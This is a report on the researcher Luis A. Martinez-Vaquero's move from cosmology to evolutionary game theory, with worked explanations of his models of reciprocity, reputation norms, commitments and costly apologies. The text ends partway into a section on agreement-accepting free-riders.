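# Luis A. Martinez-Vaquero: career and work in evolutionary game theory

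## His career, and the basic ideas of his field

Luis A. Martinez-Vaquero is a researcher at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. He works in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when individuals copy whatever earns more. Most of his papers use mathematical models to study why people give something up to help others, how reputation, agreements and apologies keep cooperation going, and when crime or intolerance spreads instead. Nearly all of them address the old puzzle of why cooperation is found everywhere in nature even though anyone who cooperates can be exploited by someone who doesn't.

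### From cosmology to game theory

He trained as a cosmologist. Consorcio Madroño's *Yepes Alonso, Gustavo*, a profile on a research portal for several Madrid universities, lists his doctoral thesis as *El proyecto CLUES simulando el universo local* ("The CLUES project: simulating the local universe"), dated 24 March 2010 and supervised by the astrophysicist Gustavo Yepes. The awarding university isn't listed, but it was probably the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, where Yepes works and where Martinez-Vaquero had an address in 2007.

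In *Constrained simulations of the local universe*, Martinez-Vaquero, Yepes and Hoffman (2007) tested a challenge to the standard model of how cosmic structure forms. Whiting had estimated the gravitational pull on 149 nearby galaxies and found no relation between that pull and the galaxies' motions. Whiting concluded that either dark matter does not lie where visible matter lies, or the uneven distribution of mass does not cause the motions. Martinez-Vaquero and his colleagues ran five simulations, three of which were built to reproduce the real layout of nearby galaxy clusters. They selected groups that resembled the Milky Way and its neighbours and repeated Whiting's calculation on them. They found no relation either, although gravity drove all the motion in the simulations. Clumps of dark matter alone gave a poor estimate of the true pull, and the estimate improved considerably when they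 included the matter between the clumps. Whiting's result was therefore not evidence against the standard model, which predicts it.

Martinez-Vaquero moved to the mathematics department of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid while he was still writing about galaxies. *High resolution simulations of the Local Group in the CLUES project*, which he wrote with Yepes and colleagues for the proceedings of a Spanish astronomy meeting of September 2010, already gives his address as that department. José A. Cuesta, a physicist by training, worked there. Cuesta had moved from the theory of complex fluids to evolutionary dynamics and other complex systems, according to *José A. Cuesta*, published by the complex systems research group Grupo Interdisciplinar de Sistemas Complejos (GISC). Consorcio Madroño's *Cuesta Ruiz, Jose Antonio* lists Martinez-Vaquero as a member of two projects at the university,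 a general one on modelling complex systems (2006 to 2012) and one on evolutionary processes in viruses, ecosystems and social behaviour (2012 to 2014).

His first papers on games came out of this group. In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (2012), he, Cuesta and Angel Sánchez mapped which strategies survive in repeated two-player games. He and Cuesta turned to reputation in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013), and in 2014 they published a model of how intolerance spreads under economic stress.

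By 2015 he was in Brussels, affiliated with the AI lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Machine Learning Group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. His main co-authors there were the computer scientists Tom Lenaerts, The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira. The four wrote a 2015 article on apology and forgiveness and a 2017 article on free-riders who accept agreements. The publication list in Consorcio Madroño's *Martinez Vaquero, Luis Alberto* also includes joint conference papers from 2016 and 2017, several of them on guilt. It also includes a 2017 paper with Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak on players who remember more than one past round.

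Martinez-Vaquero's addresses first include the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council, in 2017. His co-author there was Vito Trianni. They and Valerio Dolci modelled recruitment into criminal groups in *Evolutionary dynamics of organised crime and terrorist networks* (2019), which lists his present address as the biology department of KU Leuven in Belgium. Also from the Rome period is *Signalling boosts the evolution of cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2021), which he wrote with Trianni and Francisco C. Santos of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. It lists his current address as the International Institute for Sustainability in Rio de Janeiro. The journal version had appeared in November 2020.

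He was back in Madrid by 2023. That year he published *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* as sole author (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023), with addresses at the complex systems group and the architecture school of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, and at GISC. He also co-wrote a 2023 ecology paper on parasites in wild animals. As of October 2026, Consorcio Madroño still listed him at the Politécnica, without a job title, as a participant in a national project on complex dynamics in social, agricultural and biomedical systems that runs to August 2028. The newest articles it listed were from March 2023.

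All these dates are approximate. Work can take years to be published, so the address on a paper shows roughly when he was at an institution but is weak evidence of when he arrived or left.

### The donation game

Much of the theory starts from a very small model. In the donation game a player can help the other at a cost *c* to itself, and the other then receives a benefit *b*, with *b* greater than *c*. To help is to cooperate, and to refuse is to defect. Suppose that helping costs 1 and brings the other player 3, and that both players decide at the same time. The first player's payoffs are then:

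| First player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get nothing. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. In both cases defecting is better by exactly 1, the cost of helping. A game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated, is called a prisoner's dilemma, and the donation game is one form of it.

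In their 2012 paper, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues sort two-player games by two tensions, the temptation to defect against someone who cooperates and the risk of cooperating with someone who may defect. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game has only the temptation, the stag hunt only the risk, and the harmony game neither. In the numbers above, the temptation is the gain from 2 to 3 and the risk is the drop from 0 to −1.

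Nothing so far requires a population, or evolution. For that, let a large number of players meet at random, and let *x* be the share who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator a fraction *x* of the time, so the average payoffs are

W(C) = *bx* − *c* for cooperators, and W(D) = *bx* for defectors.

Everyone collects the same benefit *bx* from the cooperators around them. Only cooperators pay for it.

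### Copying and the replicator equation

Players in these models do not work out the best move. They look at someone else and sometimes copy. In the 2012 paper, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues draw two individuals at random and let the first compare its payoff with the second's. If the two earn the same, the first adopts the second's strategy with probability one half. The probability rises above one half if the second earns more and falls below it if the second earns less. Written out, it is

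*p* = 1/2 + Δ/(2*M*),

where Δ is how much more the second player earns and *M* is the largest payoff difference the game allows. In the table *M* is 4, the distance from −1 to 3. A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator on average, so a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 5/8, while a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 3/8. The two encounters are equally common, and defection gains ground.

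Players sometimes copy someone who earns less. The authors considered a rule under which only the better strategy attracts imitators, but rejected it because it leaves out drift, meaning that two equally good strategies should still rise and fall by luck, as they do in real populations.

In a very large population the luck averages out. What remains, apart from a constant that sets the speed, is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

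d*x*/d*t* = *x* [W(C) − W̄], with W̄ = *x*W(C) + (1 − *x*)W(D).

Putting in the payoffs of the donation game gives

d*x*/d*t* = −*c* *x*(1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both strategies are present, so the share of cooperators falls from any mixed starting point. With a cost of 1, a population that begins with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 6 per cent after five units of time, and the average payoff drops from 1.8 to about 0.1. The benefit *b* does not appear in the equation because cooperators and defectors receive it alike, so making help more valuable does not stop the decline. Cooperation needs some mechanism that directs more of the benefit to cooperators.

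The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. When many strategies compete, it often produces endless cycles that chance events in a finite population would break up. The 2012 paper therefore simulates a large but finite population, using the copying rule directly.

### Evolutionary stability

Rather than follow every path a population might take, much of the field starts with a narrower question: if everyone already uses one strategy, can a few newcomers with another strategy get in? An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that keeps them out. Write W(1|1) for what a resident earns from another resident, W(2|1) for what a newcomer earns from a resident, and so on. In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's version, residents resist the invasion if

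W(1|1) > W(2|1),

or if those two are equal and W(1|2) > W(2|2).

The first line matters most because newcomers are rare, so nearly all of everyone's payoff comes from meeting residents. Meetings with newcomers matter only when residents and newcomers do equally well against residents.

In the donation game, a population of defectors is stable because each defector earns 0, while a lone cooperator among them earns −1. A lone defector among cooperators earns 3 against their 2, so defectors can invade a population of cooperators, even though its members earn more than those in a population of defectors.

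The test covers only the start of an invasion. A newcomer that gets in may take over, or the two strategies may settle into a lasting mixture. Martinez-Vaquero notes in the 2023 paper that finding out which will happen is much harder. A strategy can also pass the test and still be difficult for a population to reach from other strategies, as the next example shows.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

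Direct reciprocity is cooperation that depends on how the same partner behaved before, so it requires repeated meetings. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Say that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *w*, so that they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn *b* − *c* in every round. A player who always defects earns *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) exceeds *b*, which simplifies to

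*w* > *c*/*b*.

With the payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if the probability of another round, *w*, is greater than one third. If *w* is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a tit-for-tat player earns an average of 20 against another tit-for-tat player, while a defector earns 3 against the same opponent.

Defection also remains stable. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round against each opponent, gains nothing later, and dies out. When *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat spreads only if it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population. The outcome of evolution can depend on the starting mix of strategies, so a list of stable strategies isn't enough to predict it.

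If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Each averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of the 2 they would get from steady cooperation. The Madrid models of both kinds of reciprocity give players a small chance of acting against their own strategy, because some strategies that look strong without errors do badly with them.

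Many encounters are between people who will never meet again, so tit-for-tat cannot work because there is no earlier move to return. Indirect reciprocity covers these cases by making help depend on how a person has treated others. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta contrast direct reciprocity, "I help you if you help me", with indirect reciprocity, "I help others to be helped by others". They also distinguish two forms of indirect reciprocity. In upstream reciprocity, someone who has received help becomes more willing to help a third person. In downstream reciprocity, people assign one another reputations based on how they treat others, and use those reputations to decide whom to help. Martinez-Vaquero's work concerns the downstream form, which is what "indirect reciprocity" means in the rest of this report.

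A rough calculation shows how reputation can make helping worthwhile. Suppose everyone has one turn as helper and one as recipient, and people help anyone they don't know to be bad. A person in good standing gives up 1, receives 3 and comes out 2 ahead. A rare person who always refuses gives up nothing, but gets help only from those who haven't heard. If a fraction *q* of the others know, the refuser expects 3(1 − *q*), which is less than 2 when *q* is above one third. In general the condition is *q* > *c*/*b*. This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat, except that the chance that others know replaces the chance of meeting again.

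Indirect reciprocity requires more of people than direct reciprocity does. They have to observe or hear about encounters they take no part in, remember who did what, and judge it. An obvious rule is to lower the reputation of anyone who refuses to help, but this also penalizes people who refuse because the other person has a bad reputation. A strategy in these models therefore combines an action rule, which determines whom to help, with a moral assessment, which determines how to judge what others do.

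## Madrid: models of reciprocity and reputation

The 2012 paper on direct reciprocity and the 2013 paper on reputation both start from a full list of simple strategies and examine which of them last when any of the others can try to invade.

### Sixteen strategies for repeated games

The 2012 paper covers all four kinds of two-player game, whereas most earlier work covered only the prisoner's dilemma. Cuesta designed the research, and Martinez-Vaquero ran the simulations.

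Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues limited players to memory-one strategies, which choose each move based only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, or both defected. Each strategy is written as four digits, which give its response to each outcome in that order, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. Always defecting is 0000, always cooperating is 1111 and tit-for-tat is 1010. There are 2⁴ = 16 strategies in all. In the main runs, players made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time.

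Two less familiar strategies, Pavlov (1001) and GRIM (1000), turn out to be important. Pavlov repeats its last move if that move earned a high payoff and switches otherwise, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. GRIM cooperates until someone defects and then keeps defecting.

The games go on indefinitely, so the relevant measure is the average payoff per round. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake in the donation game, the victim did badly and switches to defection, while the offender did well and defects again. Both have now done badly, so both return to cooperation. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, two Pavlov players average 1.94 per round out of a possible 2, while two tit-for-tat players average 1 and two GRIM players only 0.03.

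A player who always defects gets the benefit from a Pavlov player every second round, an average of about 1.5. That is less than 1.94, so defectors can't invade. To compare games, the paper sets the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. T is then the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In these units, a defector earns about T/2 against Pavlov and Pavlov players earn about 1 from each other, so Pavlov keeps defectors out only while T is below about 2.

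### A method from ecology

Checking single invasions doesn't show where a population ends up after many, so the authors borrowed a technique that Capitán, Cuesta and Bascompte had developed for food webs in *Statistical mechanics of ecosystem assembly* (2009). In their model, each stable community of species is a state, and the arrival of a new species can move the ecosystem from one state to another. The states and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states in which the ecosystem finally settles can then be calculated with standard mathematics, without simulating every possible history. The ecosystem always settled into the same set of communities, whatever order the species arrived in. At one level of resources, this set contained 68 of 3,060 communities.

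In the version for games, strategies replace species. Martinez-Vaquero and his colleagues started with 1,000 simulated players who all used one strategy, switched 1 per cent of them to another, and let players copy one another until the share using each strategy settled. The new strategy could die out, take over or coexist with the original. They ran each invasion 100 times and used the fraction of runs with each outcome as the probability of that transition. They treated every new mixture as a state for the remaining strategies to invade, and continued until no new states appeared.

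The method assumes that new strategies arrive so rarely that one invasion is over before the next begins.

### What lasts in each kind of game

The results for five of the games show the main patterns:

| Game | S | T | Where the population ends up |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 0 | Always cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.5 | 1.5 | Pavlov |
| Prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs | −0.5 | 2 | Endless turnover: GRIM 49% of the time, always defect 20%, others 31% |
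| Stag hunt | −0.5 | 0.5 | Always cooperate (55% chance), Pavlov (32%) or 0001 (13%) |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 2 | A mixture of 0100 and 0101 (69% chance), or of 0010, 0011 and 1011 (31%) |

The second row is the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, in the new units. In the stag hunt and snowdrift rows, the population can settle permanently in more than one state. Which state it reaches depends on where it started and which strategies happened to arrive first, whereas history did not matter in the ecosystem model.

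With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat can displace constant defection, but Pavlov then displaces tit-for-tat, and GRIM displaces Pavlov. Axelrod had every strategy play every other for 200 rounds and added up the scores, whereas in this model a new strategy has to invade an established population.

In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, generosity refers to how much payoff a win-stay, lose-shift player expects. An ambitious player is content only with the highest payoff, a balanced one with either of the top two, and a modest one with anything but the lowest. Balanced strategies win in harmony games and in prisoner's dilemmas where the temptation payoff, T, is below 2. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that ambitious strategies never succeed in any game. They argue that ambitious players depend on exploiting others but drive those others to extinction, and can then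 be invaded by more modest players who do well with each other.

This generosity is limited. If a Pavlov player defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, it keeps defecting because it is winning. GRIM counts as modest in the prisoner's dilemma, but with a 1 per cent error rate, a GRIM player cooperates with another GRIM player in only about 1.5 per cent of rounds. When temptation is high, ambitious strategies fail, but cooperation usually fails too.

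That bleak result was probably due largely to the small set of strategies and the rarity of mutation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, studied the same four kinds of game but allowed any probability of cooperating after each outcome and made mutation frequent. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, memory-one strategies reached the highest possible average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games. With only the 16 strategies of the 2012 paper, they reached it in some stag hunts and harmony games but fell short of it in the other games. Greater variety in the population helped by slowing the drift towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors exploit.

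### Why mixed states matter

In snowdrift games where S and T add up to more than 2, two players do best by making opposite moves. With S = 1 and T = 2, they average 1.5 each if they share the two roles equally, compared with 1 each if both always cooperate.

A population with a single strategy has trouble restoring opposite roles after a mistake. Two players using 0100 can stay in opposite roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting every round. But if the cooperator slips and both defect, they respond identically and are stuck defecting. A player using 0101 would cooperate after mutual defection, so a 0100 player and a 0101 player return to opposite roles at once. Two 0101 players would also fail, since they would switch to cooperation together. In the mixture of 0010, 0011 and 1011, players swap roles every round, and they again recover from mistakes because their strategies differ.

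No mixture of strategies in a finite population is permanent, because chance eventually eliminates all but one. A common shortcut is therefore to calculate only the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over completely. Martinez-Vaquero and his colleagues estimated that this would take more than 10¹⁵ steps in their mixtures, which is too long to observe. When they repeated the analysis using only takeover probabilities, the broad pattern remained, but every mixture disappeared, and single strategies replaced them in the snowdrift games. The odds in other games also changed, because populations pass through mixtures on their way to other states. The second analysis also showed that a few of the rarer end states in the first were not real, because 100 runs can easily miss an invasion that succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

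Nowak's simulations produced the same two ways of making opposite moves. When S was above 1, players with a memory of one round often settled into fixed roles at less than the full payoff, and they needed a memory of two rounds to get out of those roles. The 2012 results are consistent with this. With T at 2, the fixed-role mixture never appears when S is 0.5 but has a 69 per cent chance of appearing when S is 1.

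### Reputation: 4,096 strategies

Adding reputation greatly increases the number of possible strategies. In the 2013 model of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, one player at a time, the donor, decides whether to help another, the recipient. The donor regards both itself and the recipient as either good or bad, and a strategy includes an action rule for each of the four combinations. It also includes eight moral judgements, which an observer uses to judge the donor for helping or not helping in each of the same four situations. With two options for each of the 12 entries, there are 2¹² = 4,096 strategies. They are called third-order strategies because the judgement depends on the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation.

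Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa had already searched this space on the assumption that everyone shares one moral code. They found eight strategies, now known as the leading eight, that are stable and sustain high levels of help. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta dropped this assumption. In their model everyone sees every act and judges it privately, so an invader may see people as good when the residents see them as bad.

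Testing every strategy against every other would have meant about 16.8 million pairings, each with its own equations for who thinks well of whom. The authors instead tested each strategy first against only the 15 others with the same moral judgements, and then tested the survivors against all the rest. A strategy that fails the first test cannot be stable, so this method misses no stable strategies. With help worth twice its cost and a 1 per cent error rate, 38 strategies survived the first step, and the search needed only about 216,000 pairings.

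They repeated the analysis for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 and error rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In every case, the strategies that resisted all rivals with the same moral judgements also resisted all rivals with different ones. This is to be expected because, while invaders are rare, the residents' opinions determine who gets help, so an invader's moral code affects its payoff only through the invader's actions. If no other pattern of helping and refusing beats the residents', an invader can't beat them by judging others differently.

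More strategies were stable when help was worth more, and fewer when errors were common. The leading eight were stable throughout and earned the most. They agree on most points:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | *Either* | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
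| Bad | Bad | *Depends on the judgements* | *Either* | *Either* |

Three judgements can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 strategies. When both players are bad, the donor should help only if helping would earn a good reputation and refusing would not. The other stable strategies lack one or more of the shared features and earn less. With a ratio of 2 and 1 per cent errors, the leading eight earn 99 per cent of the maximum. Three strategies that condemn players for refusing to help bad players earn 90 to 91 per cent, and six that give bad players no credit for helping good ones earn about 83 per cent.

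The words "good" and "bad" have no meaning of their own in the model. A strategy that swaps them everywhere behaves the same and earns the same payoff, so stable strategies come in mirror-image pairs. To tell the two apart, the authors defined a coherence index. It measures how far a strategy judges the act it would itself perform as good and the opposite act as bad, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs. The index runs from 0 to 1, and the values for a strategy and its mirror image add up to 1. Among the more coherent members of each pair, those with high payoffs also had high coherence.

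The search covers only invasions by a single strategy into a population in which everyone uses one other strategy. The authors wanted to follow mixtures, as in the 2012 paper, but 4,096 strategies were too many. Mixtures certainly occur. When the ratio is 3, the authors counted 2,500 to 2,600 pairs in which each strategy can invade the other, and at the lower ratios they counted 1,500 to 1,700.

### A worked example

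Under the moral code known as Stern Judging, the only approved actions are helping the good and refusing to help the bad. One of the leading eight strategies uses this code and always takes the approved action, so its coherence is 1.

Let *x* be the share of people with a good reputation and *e* the probability that someone who means to help fails to. A donor meets a good recipient with probability *x*, tries to help, and keeps or gains a good name with probability 1 − *e*. With probability 1 − *x* the recipient is bad, and the donor refuses and is good in everyone's eyes. The share settles when

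*x* = *x*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *x*), so *x* = 1/(1 + *e*).

Donors help good recipients unless they slip, so the rate of help is

θ = (1 − *e*)*x* = (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*).

With *e* = 0.01, 99.0 per cent of people are good and the donor helps in 98.0 per cent of encounters. Even with *e* = 0.1, the figures are 91 and 82 per cent. Mistakes do little damage because a person who loses their good reputation can regain it the next time they are a donor.

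The same equations show that invaders fail because they earn less than residents. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and *e* = 0.01, residents earn 1.96. Players who always refuse to help earn 0.03, because they look good only after refusing a bad player. Those who help everybody earn 1.92, because they lose standing when they help bad players.

The calculation assumes an infinite population that mixes at random, so nobody meets the same person twice and direct reciprocity plays no part. It also assumes that people may fail to help but never misjudge what they see. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta left out misjudgements because keeping track of everyone's mistaken opinions would have made the search unworkable.

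### Cheating when nobody sees

In the last part of the paper, players can cheat by refusing to help, regardless of what their rules prescribe. Others discover each act of cheating with probability *p*(dis). If they don't discover it, they judge the act as if the cheater had followed the rules.

Take an honest population that uses the strategy above, and ignore errors. A single cheat saves the cost *c*. If others discover it, the cheat has a bad name until their next turn as donor, and misses one benefit *b* on average. Honesty therefore resists a little cheating when

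*b* · *p*(dis) > *c*.

Hamilton's rule in biology has the same form: helping a relative can evolve when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. Here the chance of discovery takes the place of relatedness. The threshold, *c*/*b*, is the same as in the earlier rough calculation for reputation.

The rule applies to small amounts of cheating in an honest population. If everyone already cheats with probability *p*(ch), a good name brings less help and is less worth protecting. For this strategy and three others of the leading eight, the required chance of discovery rises to

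*p*(dis) > *c* / [*b*(1 − *p*(ch))].

When *b* is three times *c*, a population that cheats a third of the time must discover half of all cheats to stop cheating from growing. If it cheats more than two thirds of the time, even discovering every cheat isn't enough. Under two of the leading eight, which condemn anything one bad person does to another, discovering 43 per cent is enough in the first case. The paper compares this result with reports about the Yámana of Patagonia, who routinely shared food but sometimes cheated when the catch was easy to hide.

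The rule depends heavily on the assumption that an undiscovered cheat gets the same credit as someone who followed the rules. If all unseen acts left reputations unchanged instead, people would lose their good reputations less often but take longer to regain them, and in the long run the two effects would cancel. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) reports a similar result for a model with private and noisy opinions, where missing information mainly changes how quickly the population settles, not whether cooperation is stable.

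### When people disagree

Where reputations are public, later work supports the special place of the leading eight. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, showed that when errors are rare and each judgement is fixed as either good or bad, only 24 strategies are both stable and fully cooperative. Eight of these are the leading eight, which require only that *b* exceed *c*. The other 16 let people with bad reputations regain good ones by refusing to help, and require *b* to be more than twice *c*. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived exact stability conditions for any error rate and included the errors of judgement that the 2013 paper left out.

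Private opinions are much more damaging. The 2013 model includes them, but people with the same moral code always agree because they all see the same acts and never misread them. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tested what happens if invaders start out with some mistaken opinions, but not what happens if mistakes keep occurring. With a ratio of 2 and 1 per cent errors, such invaders could spread against about 850 strategies, none of which was among the stable ones.

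According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021), disagreements about reputations can multiply, and the leading eight social norms sustain cooperation less well when judgements are private and noisy. For example, if Ana wrongly thinks Ben is bad and refuses to help him, Carla, who thinks Ben is good, will judge Ana to be bad. Anyone who disagrees with Carla about Ana will soon disagree with her about others.

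The equations in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) show how much this can harm the strategy in the worked example. With public reputations and no errors of judgement, they give the same share of good people, 1/(1 + *e*). If observers form their opinions separately, the share falls to exactly one half, however small the error rates are. Half the population then also sees a newcomer who never helps anyone as good, and the newcomer earns more than the residents by avoiding the cost of helping.

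## Brussels: agreements, apology and free-riders

In Brussels, Martinez-Vaquero worked on a way to sustain cooperation that needs no reputations, in which players make an agreement before they play.

The starting point was a one-round model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) presented in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*. One player, the proposer, can offer a commitment, which is an agreement that both will cooperate and that a player who defects will compensate the other. Setting up the agreement costs the proposer *E*. Proposers compete successfully against every kind of defector if *E* is less than two thirds of the net gain from cooperation, *b* − *c*, and the compensation, *δ*, is more than *c* + 3*E*/4.

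The limit on *E* comes from acceptors, players who accept offers but never make them and so never pay *E*. The limit on *δ* comes from players who accept an offer and then defect.

### When an agreement breaks

The proposer gives up payoff only once to arrange a commitment, so the loss per round is smaller in a long relationship. But over many rounds somebody will eventually defect by mistake, and the players need a plan for how to respond. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues studied this problem in the repeated donation game in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015).

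Their model has 100 players who meet in random pairs for games averaging ten rounds. In the main examples, helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, proposing a commitment lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.25 to set it up, and the compensation is 4. Two proposers who meet split the 0.25. Players make mistakes, as in the Madrid models, at rates the researchers varied.

A strategy specifies three things: whether a player proposes commitments, only accepts them or refuses them; whether the player cooperates or defects while a commitment is in force; and what the player does at other times. When no commitment is in force, a player can always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or play the reverse of tit-for-tat. This gives 20 strategies, since players who refuse every commitment don't need a rule for how to act during one.

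A commitment ends when a player defects and pays the compensation. The two players can then keep playing without one or stop playing. They face the same choice if they never reach an agreement. Martinez-Vaquero and his colleagues analysed the four combinations of these choices separately.

In all four scenarios, and at most error rates, the most successful players proposed commitments and kept them. After a breach, they did best by defecting for the rest of the game rather than walking away. Where players had to stop after a breach, proposers survived only if fewer than about one move in ten was a mistake. When each strategy could include its own choice of scenario, the best ones still retaliated, apart from a few cases of tit-for-tat.

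Without commitments, tit-for-tat is the most important strategy in this game when errors are rare. Commitments make it less useful because they already secure cooperation with willing partners, so what a player does outside an agreement matters mainly against people who refused an offer or broke a promise. Defecting against them avoids the payoff lost by helping, and it also leaves cheaters worse off. A player who accepts a commitment and defects at once gains 2, loses 4 and then gets nothing from a partner who retaliates, while two honest players who make no mistakes earn about 10 each.

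Even though these players defect after every breach, they raise the overall level of cooperation. Cooperation was highest, at about 0.6, in the scenario where players always keep playing. There was less outright defection in the scenarios where players walk away, but only because many rounds went unplayed.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compare this result with an earlier experiment by Cherry and McEvoy, in which groups that arranged a commitment cooperated at high rates. When the commitment failed to form, people cooperated less than those who never had the chance to make one. This finding fits the model's prediction that players defect outside an agreement, although it concerns agreements that never formed rather than ones that broke.

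Retaliation is wasteful when the breach was an accident. Under the model's rules, if two honest players each slip 1 per cent of the time, their commitment lasts about 8.5 of the ten rounds, counting the round in which it breaks. At 10 per cent, it lasts about 3.7.

### The price of an apology

The second half of the 2015 paper adds apology as a way to save the agreement. A player who defects can apologise by paying the partner an amount *γ*, and the partner then forgives and the commitment continues. A defector who doesn't apologise pays the compensation *δ* instead, and the commitment ends.

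The danger is that someone will defect on purpose in every round and apologise every time. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, each round between such a cheat and an honest partner turns out as follows:

| Apology payment | Cheat earns | Honest partner earns |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two honest players earn 1 each. If a cheat must give up 0.5 to apologise, it earns more than 1, because apologising takes less from its payoff than helping would. The commitment even protects the cheat, since the partner has to keep cooperating as long as the cheat apologises. If the cheat must give up 2, it loses everything it gained by cheating, and the honest partner loses nothing.

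The authors also derived the threshold formally, by asking which of two strategies is more likely to take over from the other. In a large population this is the strategy that earns more when it meets both types equally often. Take an honest proposer and a cheating proposer, and ignore accidents. The set-up cost is the same for both and cancels out. The honest player earns *b* − *c* from another honest player and *γ* − *c* from a cheat. The cheat earns *b* − *γ* from an honest player and nothing from another cheat. Honesty therefore wins when

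(*b* − *c*) + (*γ* − *c*) > *b* − *γ*, which simplifies to *γ* > *c*.

A cheating acceptor is harder to beat because it also avoids the set-up cost. For a single round, the condition becomes *γ* > *c* + 3*E*/4, or about 1.19 with the values above. Over a longer game the set-up cost matters less, so the threshold moves closer to *c*.

The upper limit is less strict. The paper concludes that an apology (*γ*) should cost more than cooperating and less than the compensation for a breach (*δ*), which in the example means between 1 and 4. Honest players who apologised did best in that range. When a tenth of all moves were mistakes and players always played on, they still dominated up to a *γ* of about 7, above which players who retaliated and never apologised did better. Once *γ* exceeds *δ*, apologisers are at a disadvantage against people who don't apologise, because they pay *γ* for their own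 mistakes and receive only *δ* for the other side's. They probably remain successful somewhat beyond that point because their commitments with one another survive.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, apologies that cost more than *c* raised cooperation well above the level that retaliation alone achieved, while apologies that cost less lowered it. A free apology is equivalent to forgiving without an apology, and it helped only when the benefit of cooperation was large compared with its cost.

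In a further version, players chose both how much to pay when they apologised and how much to demand from others. Demanding more than one would pay was always a losing strategy, because two players who do this can never forgive each other and any slip ends their agreement. Very expensive apologies also died out, and the successful payments fell in much the same range as before.

Experiments give some support to the idea that apologies need to be costly. Ohtsubo and Watanabe found that people regard a costlier apology as more sincere, and the 2015 paper cites similar results from other experiments. All of these experiments predate the model, so they were not designed to test its thresholds.

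In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with language models as the players. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologise and offer compensation, and then asked for their next moves. When only one copy had defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not of Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Payment alone therefore did not guarantee cooperation, but the experiment does not test the threshold either, because the models chose how much to pay and the game ended after the next move. Han co-wrote the paper, but Martinez-Vaquero did not.

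### Free-riders who keep defectors out

The 2015 paper uses only takeover probabilities, the shortcut that leaves out mixed states, so it cannot show proposers and acceptors coexisting. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues therefore returned to the ecosystem method from the Madrid work in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017).

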